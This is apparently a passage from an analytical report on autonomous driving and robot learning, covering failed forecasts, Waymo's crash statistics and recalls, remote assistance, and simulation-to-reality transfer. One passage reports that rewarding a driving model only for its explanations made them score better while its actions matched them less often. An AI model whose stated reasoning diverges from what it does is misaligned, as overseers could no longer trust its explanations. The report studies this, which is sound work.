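| Morgan Stanley, 2013–14 | Complete autonomy as early as 2018, throughout the market by 2026 | People still drive most cars in 2026 | Quartz |
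| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2014 | A change lasting decades, with 2035 as the date to look to | Still open | Quartz |
| Tesla, 2015 | Full autonomy within three years | Not by 2018 | Quartz |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most of its rides in autonomous cars within five years | People drove most rides in 2021 | Pushing Pixels |
| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary, 2016 | Fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 | Car buyers could get only driver assistance | The NESS |
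| General Motors | Mass production without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 | Not by 2019 | AEI |
| Ford | The same by 2021 | Not by 2021 | AEI |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in about two years | Not by 2021 | AEI |

Several of these companies then left the business. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, their joint venture. The Conversation reports that they turned from Level 4 on the industry's automation scale to Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car needs a person watching the road all the time, a Level 3 car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, and a Level 4 car can drive within a defined area without anyone ready to take over.

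Writers who compile such lists are looking for forecasts that failed, so the table can't show how often technology forecasts fail in general. Most of the forecasters in the table had cars, rides or shares to sell. Kalanick did too, but he was much more cautious. Rodney Brooks, who publishes dated technology predictions and grades them himself, was also more cautious. As of his January 2020 update, he had not yet found any of his predicted dates to be too pessimistic.

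The optimists seem to have assumed that a good demonstration meant most of the work was done. The demonstration itself can also be misleading. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself, and AEI reports that a former Tesla engineer later testified to helping stage it.

### Is driving a guide to the rest of AI?

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think the delay shows how slowly AI spreads in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produces better data, which makes the system better again. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while cars needed over two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the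 last. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem a "capability-reliability gap" and expect AI to keep spreading slowly in high-stakes fields.

Some of their evidence is about software alone. A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. If this is the same problem that held up self-driving cars, then deployment is slow because errors can have serious consequences, and it would also be slow for plenty of work done entirely on computers.

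Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in a research laboratory in relative isolation. The two sides disagree about whether inventors can keep making progress without feedback from people using their products. Driving is good evidence that products need such feedback, but weaker evidence that research does, because failed experiments rarely kill anyone. Even the blogger oliviahelens, who argues in a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

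Driving may instead have been a special case. People drive about 92 million miles for each death (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles), and few jobs have such a high standard to meet. A robot that drops one sock in a hundred is still useful, and it can pick the sock up again. A car at motorway speed can't safely pause while its software works out what to do, and the people it might hit never agreed to take part in a test. If so, self-driving cars took so long because they had to be almost perfectly reliable in public, and robots that work behind a fence or handle cheap objects could arrive much sooner.

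This fits the history fairly well, since cars could handle ordinary traffic by about 2010 and much of the later work was on rare events and validation. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even in booking travel or answering customers, mistakes are serious enough that companies can't simply let software learn on the job.

Driving also had advantages that robotic manipulation lacks. It needs only two numbers per action, it involves no deliberate contact with objects, and every human driver can supply demonstrations. A household robot faces a lower standard of reliability but a harder control problem, and we can't tell from one case which difference matters more. Self-driving developers also spent some of the two decades waiting for better neural networks, which later robotics projects won't have to do.

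So the delay supports the connection claim, because operating a car well proved to be a hard technical problem. But the difficulty was mostly in judgement, so a model with better judgement might reduce it.

### Driving with a language model

People can cope with a mattress on the road even if they have never seen one there, because they know what mattresses are and what happens when a car hits one. Engineers hope that models trained on language and images can supply this kind of knowledge. Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. At a construction site, for example, it wrote that it was nudging to the right to avoid the barriers.

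*Alpamayo-R1* gives the typical limit for a driving system as 100 milliseconds from image to planned path. The paper's model takes 99 milliseconds, with about 20 spent processing the images and other inputs, 70 writing 40 tokens of reasoning, and 9 producing the path. Without the reasoning, it would take 29. If it also wrote out the path token by token, as a language model normally would, the total would be 312 milliseconds, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels over four metres. To avoid this delay, a separate network generates the whole path at once and refines it in five steps.

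The reasoning helped somewhat. In 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, the car left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The other road users followed recorded paths and could not react to the car. Nvidia's researchers then tested the model in a real car in city traffic, where it needed no human intervention. They don't say how far it drove, so the test is almost no evidence about the long tail.

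A good explanation also didn't guarantee good driving. When the researchers rewarded the model only for its reasoning, the average grade for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of cases in which its actions matched its explanations fell from 62% to 53%, and its predicted paths got slightly worse. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match rate to 85%.

The 99-millisecond figure comes from a powerful workstation graphics card, and fitting such a model into a car is a further problem. IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the ten-billion-parameter version released that January as a teacher, which developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* says that a later, 32-billion-parameter version serves the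 same purpose. In November 2026 Nvidia described Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model that runs on a car's own computer and saves time by reasoning only when needed. An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's page puts the Edge model's delay at 160 to 190 milliseconds, still above the limit Nvidia's researchers had called typical a year earlier.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first passenger car to use Alpamayo, was due on US roads in early 2026. Kundu reports in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut* that the car would offer what Nvidia calls "Level 2++" driver assistance, which leaves a person responsible for watching the road.

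## How safely do driverless cars drive now, and what help do they need?

Waymo has carried the public in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, the latest figures available in late November. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

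Waymo describes the gap as 841 fewer injury crashes, which is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the distance:

$$(3.77 - 0.67) \times 271.3 \approx 841$$

In September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) explains that the company counts at least one injured person per crash. Nobody can identify these people. The number comes from subtracting an observed rate from an estimated one, so "at least" is too confident, and the total depends on how accurate the estimated rate of 3.77 is.

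### Where the human figure comes from

Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the places where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of counting crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo records only its own car's distance, so the second rate is the fair comparison. Across the United States in 2022, the two methods gave 1.9 and 3.3 per million miles.
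3. It raises the injury rate to include crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, puts these at 32% of injury crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Step 3 makes a noticeable difference. If the police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, the rate in their records is about $3.77 \times 0.68 \approx 2.56$. Compared with that rate, Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%, and the 841 crashes would shrink to about 514. Some correction is clearly right, since Waymo has to report its crashes and many people don't report theirs, but one national percentage may not suit every city. Airbag crashes are a useful check because Waymo applies no correction to the human figures for them, and its cars still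 have 82% fewer.

The 95% figure is less certain because it depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three for its cars and 58 for human drivers. The company counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks cases without a report as "unknown". Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%, which would still be very large.

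### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation backed by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, which left 736 crashes. Companies had been reporting incidents that most drivers would ignore, such as scraping the underside of the car on the way into a car park, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They concluded that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them.

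Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot reports a human rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, the observed rate could differ from the true one by chance alone, but the plausible range of about 1.0 to 1.6 is still far below the human rate.

To account for unreported crashes, Waymo added an estimate of them to the human total, while IIHS removed minor incidents from the robotaxi total. Waymo found that its robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and IIHS found 81% fewer. This is good evidence that Waymo's correction didn't create the robotaxis' advantage. The two results aren't fully independent, because IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage data and the 50 million miles it analyzed overlap with the 271 million in Waymo's analysis.

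The two sets of results agree less well city by city:

| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and (human benchmark) | Difference, injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference, all crashes worth reporting, 2021–24 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (1.95) | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | 0.67 (6.71) | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (2.49) | −65% | −71% |
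| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (3.25) | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (6.44) | −87% | Not studied |

Austin was the only city where IIHS found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for people, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. The gap between the San Francisco estimates matters more, because that city accounts for most of the headline number. Repeating the subtraction for San Francisco alone gives about 498 crashes, nearly 60% of the 841. The outside researchers at IIHS found a much smaller advantage there than Waymo did, 35% compared with 90%, but the two figures don't contradict each other because IIHS included crashes without injuries and used older data.

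### Objections to the comparison

Some critics say the human crash record is easy to beat because the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo has a fairly strong reply. Emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, but these are only about a quarter of all crashes, so braking alone would prevent around an eighth. Waymo's largest gains are at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404.

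Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, on which it collaborated with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages, and 90% fewer than newer ones from model years 2018 to 2021. The study was still under peer review when Waymo described it.

The point about distracted drivers is harder to answer, because nobody publishes how many miles people drive while drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Without those figures, Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Its cars are safer than the average driver, but we don't know whether they are safer than a sober, attentive one.

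Many of the miles are also driven without passengers, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts the share at nearly half in California. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. But airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied, and the airbag figures show a similar advantage.

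Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on averages at all. According to Infobae, he argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. In March 2026, for example, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that delays like this rarely appear in the federal data. Koopman is right that a crash rate omits this kind of harm, though it could still be correct.

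IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but he says federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the public can check Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage.

It isn't yet clear whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to compare death rates, and at the national rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. The 275 million miles in RAND's calculation would be enough for the comparison only if nobody had died. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit the rider and drove away. Waymo's car doesn't seem to have caused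 this crash. Even if this were the only death, drivers of average safety would have one death or none over that distance about a fifth of the time.

### Cones, floods and police

None of these comparisons includes freeways, which have given Waymo serious trouble. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

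NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones the following spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company then paused all freeway rides and issued a recall to update the software on 3,871 vehicles. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

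Even after the repair, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the roadworks incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that testing would continue with specialists behind the wheel.

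Waymo says its cars deal with construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so the known failures are a tiny share of encounters. But the failures came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones. One correction can also reach all of them, and Waymo updated the whole recalled fleet in two weeks.

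According to The American Bazaar (2026), this was Waymo's sixth recall. Earlier ones dealt with low-speed collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles, illegal driving around school buses, and flooded roads. The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* (2026) reports that Waymo then barred its cars from more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded fast road, while it worked on a permanent solution. In May it still had to suspend service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooding, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026).

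### The people who help

Waymo's cars work only in places that the company has prepared. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) describes how human drivers first map a new city's streets, after which Waymo tests its cars there with specialists on board. By November 2026 Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas. The cities in its safety figures get almost no snow, so the figures can't be used to judge how safely the cars drive in winter conditions.

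When a driverless car can't interpret a scene, it can also send a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the situation and gives advice that the car can reject. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and they don't steer the cars, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

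People can't be secretly driving the fleet, since 70 staff could attend to only about 2% of the cars at once. But the staffing figures don't show how often the cars need help. The fleet was driving about four million miles a week, so if each request took a minute and the staff worked without a break, they could handle one request for every six miles. The actual rate is presumably much lower. According to Particle News' summary of a Waymo letter, the cars resolve most requests before a person responds. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it.

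Remote advice can also be wrong. TechDefused describes a case from Markey's report in which a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect input.

Other help has to come in person. During the Atlanta floods, one car reportedly needed recovery. Police officers and road workers help too, though they haven't agreed to. In the November freeway incident, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

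### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS, so it is unclear whether its results are typical. IIHS researchers counted 10 crashes worth reporting for Amazon's Zoox and 50 for Cruise. Ten crashes over 100 million miles would be a far better record than ten over one million, so these counts alone don't show how safely the cars drive.

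In early 2026, Tesla's remote staff were allowed to drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour, while Waymo's could only prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, according to the transport journalist Hawkins. Most of Tesla's robotaxis also still had a safety employee on board. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab in November, one day after its launch in Austin. An opened investigation isn't evidence of a defect, and it doesn't provide a crash rate.

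Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai run their main robotaxi services outside NHTSA's jurisdiction. Comparing their safety with Waymo's would require crash reports and driverless mileage from Chinese cities, the same definition of a crash, and a crash rate for human drivers in those cities. Companies often announce total rides or miles, but these totals can't replace that data.

### Steering is not the weak point

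In Waymo's worst failures, the software chose the wrong place to go, but the machinery worked. The car that met the flood detected the water and braked, and the cars in the Bay Area steered between the cones without hitting anything. Remote assistance divides the work in the same way, with the computer steering and people helping it interpret the scene. Steering from the overseas centres would be hard because of the delay, which Particle News puts at a typical 250 milliseconds each way. At 30 miles per hour, a car would travel nearly seven metres between sending an image and receiving an instruction, even if the person reacted instantly.

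Software drives on ordinary city streets with fewer injuries than the average human driver, which is strong evidence against any version of the connection claim on which software can't operate machinery well in public. The long delay still shows that the connection was hard to make. Waymo's system is built for driving, so we can't tell from its success how a general-purpose model would do with a car it had never encountered.

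This evidence applies poorly to robot hands, because Waymo's 271 million miles include no practice at gripping things firmly enough to hold them without breaking them. A car in doubt on a city street can often stop and wait for advice, but a glass slipping out of a gripper will hit the floor before a remote worker can help.

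## How much can simulation replace practice in the real world?

Practice on a real robot is slow and sometimes breaks the robot, and after a failed attempt somebody usually has to put the objects back. Many robot builders therefore train policies in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and the things around it would move. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. They note that a simulated robot can't hurt anyone, that researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, and that graphics chips can run thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time.

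Simulation can save a huge amount of real-world practice. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a hand that OpenAI trained over several months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. A thousand real hands working day and night would have needed about 13 years. They would also have kept breaking, since OpenAI had to have several parts of its hand redesigned even though all the training took place in simulation.

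If simulated practice were as good as real practice, computing power would limit how fast robots learn, and a shortage of robots and operators would matter much less.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the loss of performance caused by differences between the simulator and the world. Aljalbout and colleagues use the term for the differences and call the loss the "performance gap". Most simulators treat a robot's arm as perfectly rigid, but real arms bend under load. Simulated motors typically respond instantly, while real ones lag and have slack in their gears. Simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops when a robot accelerates hard, so the motors produce less torque than in simulation.

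Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that exploits the simulator's errors. If a simulator lets fingertips sink slightly into an object, which makes the object stick to them, a policy may learn to rely on the sticking to pick things up, and then drop real objects.

The most direct remedy is to measure the real machine and adjust the simulator until the two match, which engineers call system identification. OpenAI's researchers sent the same series of commands to the real hand and the simulated one, with both moving freely in the air, and found that the joints ended up in visibly different positions. On the real hand, as on a human one, the part of a finger nearer the palm bends before the tip, but in the simulator both parts bent by about the same amount. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each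 finger, then tuned the settings to minimize the difference in joint positions. These changes improved performance significantly.

System identification works best for things that engineers can measure in advance and that stay the same. This is mostly true of a robot's own fingers, apart from wear, but not of the contents of a stranger's kitchen.

### Training in many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation deals with unknown quantities by varying them. Instead of training a policy in one simulator, engineers train it in a huge number of slightly different ones, and hope that the real world will be similar enough to some of them. The objective is to find the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest expected reward over the whole range:

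$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P_\phi}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \lambda)}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t \right]\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a list of simulator settings, such as an object's mass and friction, and $P_\phi$ is the distribution from which the computer draws them. The limits $\phi$ set how far each setting can vary. For each draw, the policy produces a run $\tau$ and collects a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The inner expectation is the policy's average score in one simulated world, and the outer expectation averages that score over all the worlds. A policy that works at only one value of friction therefore gets a low overall average.

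The ranges are hard to choose. If they are too narrow, they may not include the real values, but a policy that starts with very wide ranges may never succeed often enough to learn. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Their program starts with the values measured on the real hand, then repeatedly sets one quantity to the edge of its range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. By the end of training, the simulated Rubik's cube could weigh from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity could range from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

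Randomising the simulated training images greatly improved the hand's vision in the real world. A network trained on images of the cube without randomised lighting, colours and camera angles misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation, but by 129 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 per trial. The researchers chose the ranges over which the simulator's settings varied. The policy averaged 43 targets in simulation and 19 on the real hand. When the researchers ran it again in 2019, after changing the hand and its surroundings, it reached only 4. The best policy trained with automatically set ranges reached 32.

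The Rubik's cube was harder. A standard solving program chose the moves, so the hand only had to carry them out. A full solution took 43 steps: 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed all 43 in two of ten attempts and at least 22 in six of ten. A policy trained with the manually chosen ranges never completed half the steps. If steps failed independently, the best policy's 20% completion rate would require about 96% success on each step ($0.2^{1/43} \approx 0.96$).

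These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to work out those angles from cameras, it got halfway in two of ten attempts and never finished, even though a motion-capture system still tracked the fingertips. The hand showed that a policy can learn delicate finger movements entirely in simulation, but it was unreliable and still needed its specially equipped cage.

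The policy also seems to have learned to adapt to whatever cube it was holding. In simulated tests, its flips got faster, from around 5.6 seconds for the first to 4 seconds later on, and they slowed down again when the researchers erased the policy's network memory halfway through. A separate network could predict from that memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. This ability to adapt may be why the real hand could still make some moves while wearing a rubber glove, which it had never worn in training.

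### Learning from a teacher that sees more

Another method uses information that exists only inside the simulator. A real walking robot can't directly sense how slippery the ground is, but a simulator has the exact number. Engineers can use it as follows:

1. Train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, and give it the hidden quantities, such as the friction of the ground and the exact weight of the robot's load.
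2. Train a student policy to choose the same actions using only the readings that the real robot would have.
3. Put the student on the real robot.

The student can often work out the hidden quantities from what has just happened. If the legs have been sliding further than usual, the ground is probably slippery.

But a student can't always copy a teacher that sees more. A teacher that knows there is ice ahead will shorten its steps early, but the student can't detect the ice until it gets there. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid walking project that also gave the student its own rewards, so that it wasn't limited to imitating the teacher. They also describe rapid motor adaptation, in which one network estimates a short summary of the current conditions and the policy adjusts its actions to match.

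Walking is one of the clearest successes of simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues say that training many simulated robots in parallel has led to four-legged robots that walk robustly over difficult terrain, and more recently to two-legged ones. Builders of these robots also randomly vary the simulator's settings and often penalise large or jerky actions, which real motors follow poorly.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

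Some projects add a little real data after training in simulation. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this with Swift, a racing drone that uses only onboard sensors and computing. Swift's policy sets the total thrust and three rates of rotation. The policy first trained for 50 minutes on a single workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying in parallel.

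The researchers then flew the real drone around the track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They compared this recording with the drone's own position estimates and with the simulator's predictions. They used the differences to model both kinds of error, added these models to the simulator, and trained the policy there a little longer.

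Swift raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races, including more than half of those against each pilot, and set the fastest time by half a second. Part of its advantage did not come from simulation. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot. The pilots had the advantage of cameras that refreshed four times as fast. Swift had no training in recovering from a crash, and its vision could fail if the lighting changed.

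The 50 seconds of data were crucial. Kaufmann's team did not randomise how the drone flew, although Aljalbout and colleagues list champion-level drone racing among the achievements of domain randomisation. In the team's simulated tests, a policy that relied on randomisation couldn't complete a single lap once realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors were added. That comparison favours Swift, because the other policy had no real data. With the team's model of the sensor errors, the other policy did better but still couldn't complete the track reliably.

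### Why handling objects is harder

A racing drone touches only air unless it crashes, and the forces on it change fairly smoothly with its speed. If the simulator gets the air resistance slightly wrong, the drone flies a bit wide and corrects itself. When a gripper holds an object, a small simulation error can make no difference or ruin the attempt.

Suppose a two-fingered gripper holds a mug of 0.35 kg, which weighs about 3.43 newtons. If each finger presses with force $N$ and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, friction can hold up at most $2\mu N$. In the simulator $\mu$ is 0.5, and the policy has learned to press with 4 newtons:

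$$2 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 4.0\ \text{newtons} > 3.43$$

The grasp is stable. But the real mug is slightly wet, so its $\mu$ is 0.4:

$$2 \times 0.4 \times 4 = 3.2\ \text{newtons} < 3.43$$

The grip is 0.23 newtons too weak to hold the mug, so the mug accelerates downwards at about 0.66 metres per second squared. It slides 8 centimetres in half a second, which is probably enough to leave the gripper. If the error in the friction had been 10% instead of 20%, giving a $\mu$ of 0.45, the grip could have supported 3.6 newtons and the mug would not have slipped.

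Domain randomisation can solve this by teaching a firmer grip. If $\mu$ varies from 0.3 to 0.7 during training, the policy has to press with at least 5.7 newtons to hold the mug every time. A mug can withstand that force, but a paper cup might buckle. To handle delicate objects, a robot needs to sense by touch when they start to slip and adjust its grip, but simulators often idealise touch sensors, according to Aljalbout and colleagues.

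A single friction coefficient doesn't fully describe real contact, because surfaces deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and an object can switch between sticking, sliding and coming loose. Simulators use simpler rules, such as contact at a few points, because exact calculations would be too slow. Speed is one of the main reasons to use a simulator, so this limits how much more accurate physics can help.

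Walking robots make contact too, so contact alone can't explain the difference. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with the same feet, which its builders can measure, and if a foot slides, the robot can usually take another step. A household robot has to handle objects that nobody has measured, and if a glass slips, it may break before the robot can try again.

### From simulated tabletops to real ones

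Recent projects have nevertheless transferred some object-handling skills from simulation to real robots. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested robot policies on a small arm whose parts cost $120 to $150. People teleoperated a simulated version of the arm to record 3,629 demonstrations, such as putting objects in a bin or placing one between two others. Hickok trained four vision-language-action models on these recordings and ran them on the real arm, in a room that didn't appear in the training data. The best model completed 24 of 45 tasks, or 53%. The models had already been trained on other robot data, so the result doesn't show what simulation can do alone. Hickok also cites MolmoB0T, a policy that succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place attempts without any real demonstrations.

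Every policy did worse on the real arm than in the simulator. One of them, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok's explanation is that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. Weighing the bin would have revealed the difference, and some of the gap is probably just as easy to fix. But Brooks's argument that today's humanoids won't become dexterous is about hands, and these results give little reason to doubt it, because the test used a simple gripper and only rigid objects.

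### Learned world models

Engineers can train a neural network on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action, instead of writing down the physics. Such a network is called a world model, and a policy can act inside its predictions as it would in a simulator. World models are attractive for ropes or piles of small objects, which are hard to describe with equations.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tests four policies both in a world model and on a real robot. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile, with 20 starting positions for each. Policies that did better in the model also tended to do better on the robot, although scores in the model were slightly higher. But the starting positions resembled those in the model's training data, so the results are weak evidence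 about unfamiliar situations.

World models can also be too optimistic. Hickok cites research which found that released models often predict success for attempts that failed. If most of the recordings used to train a network show a gripper closing on a mug and lifting it, the network may predict that the mug will rise even when the fingers have missed. A policy that practised in such a model could learn movements that miss the mug. World models also have to be trained on recordings of real attempts, so they reduce the need for real experience but don't remove it.

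### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

A simulator that is too inaccurate for training could still be useful for testing, if policies that score well in it also do well in reality. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation coefficient, $r$, which is 1 when real scores rise in exact proportion to simulated ones. It doesn't measure whether the scores are equal, so $r$ would still be 1 if every real success rate were half the simulated one.

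Most recent studies find high correlations between performance in simulation and in the real world. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897, which suggests simulators can be good enough to compare policies on at least some soft objects. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general handling tasks, but only 0.74 when it includes three tasks that need precision, because the policy rarely completed those in simulation.

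The four policies and a language model that directed the best of them ranked in the same order in Hickok's simulator as on the real arm. Two rankings of five systems would match by chance once in 120 times. But the bottom two systems were separated by the result of a single attempt on the real arm, so a repeat could easily have swapped them.

The actual success rates were much further apart. The table also includes results from *GSWorld* (2025), which instead trained policies on real data and then ran them in a simulator.

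| Policy | Data for its final training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxea 0.5 | Simulated | 67% | 53% | Hickok |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulated | 56% | 24% | Hickok |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Simulated | 49% | 18% | Hickok |
| MolmoAct2 | Simulated | 24% | 16% | Hickok |
| ACT | Real | 41% | 50% | *GSWorld* |
| $\pi_0$ | Real | 43.5% | 55% | *GSWorld* |

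All six policies did better in the kind of world they had trained in, simulated or real, so a simulated score can be too low as well as too high. The gap between simulated and real success also varied in size, from about 9 to 31 points before rounding, so no standard correction would turn a simulated score into a real one, even if we knew the direction of the gap.

Safety scores have the same problem. In each of the four settings in *MANIGUARD* (2026), the safest of three policies in simulation was also the safest on the real robot, but how often each policy was unsafe differed between the two. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real robot, so the simulator at least showed what kind of accident to expect.

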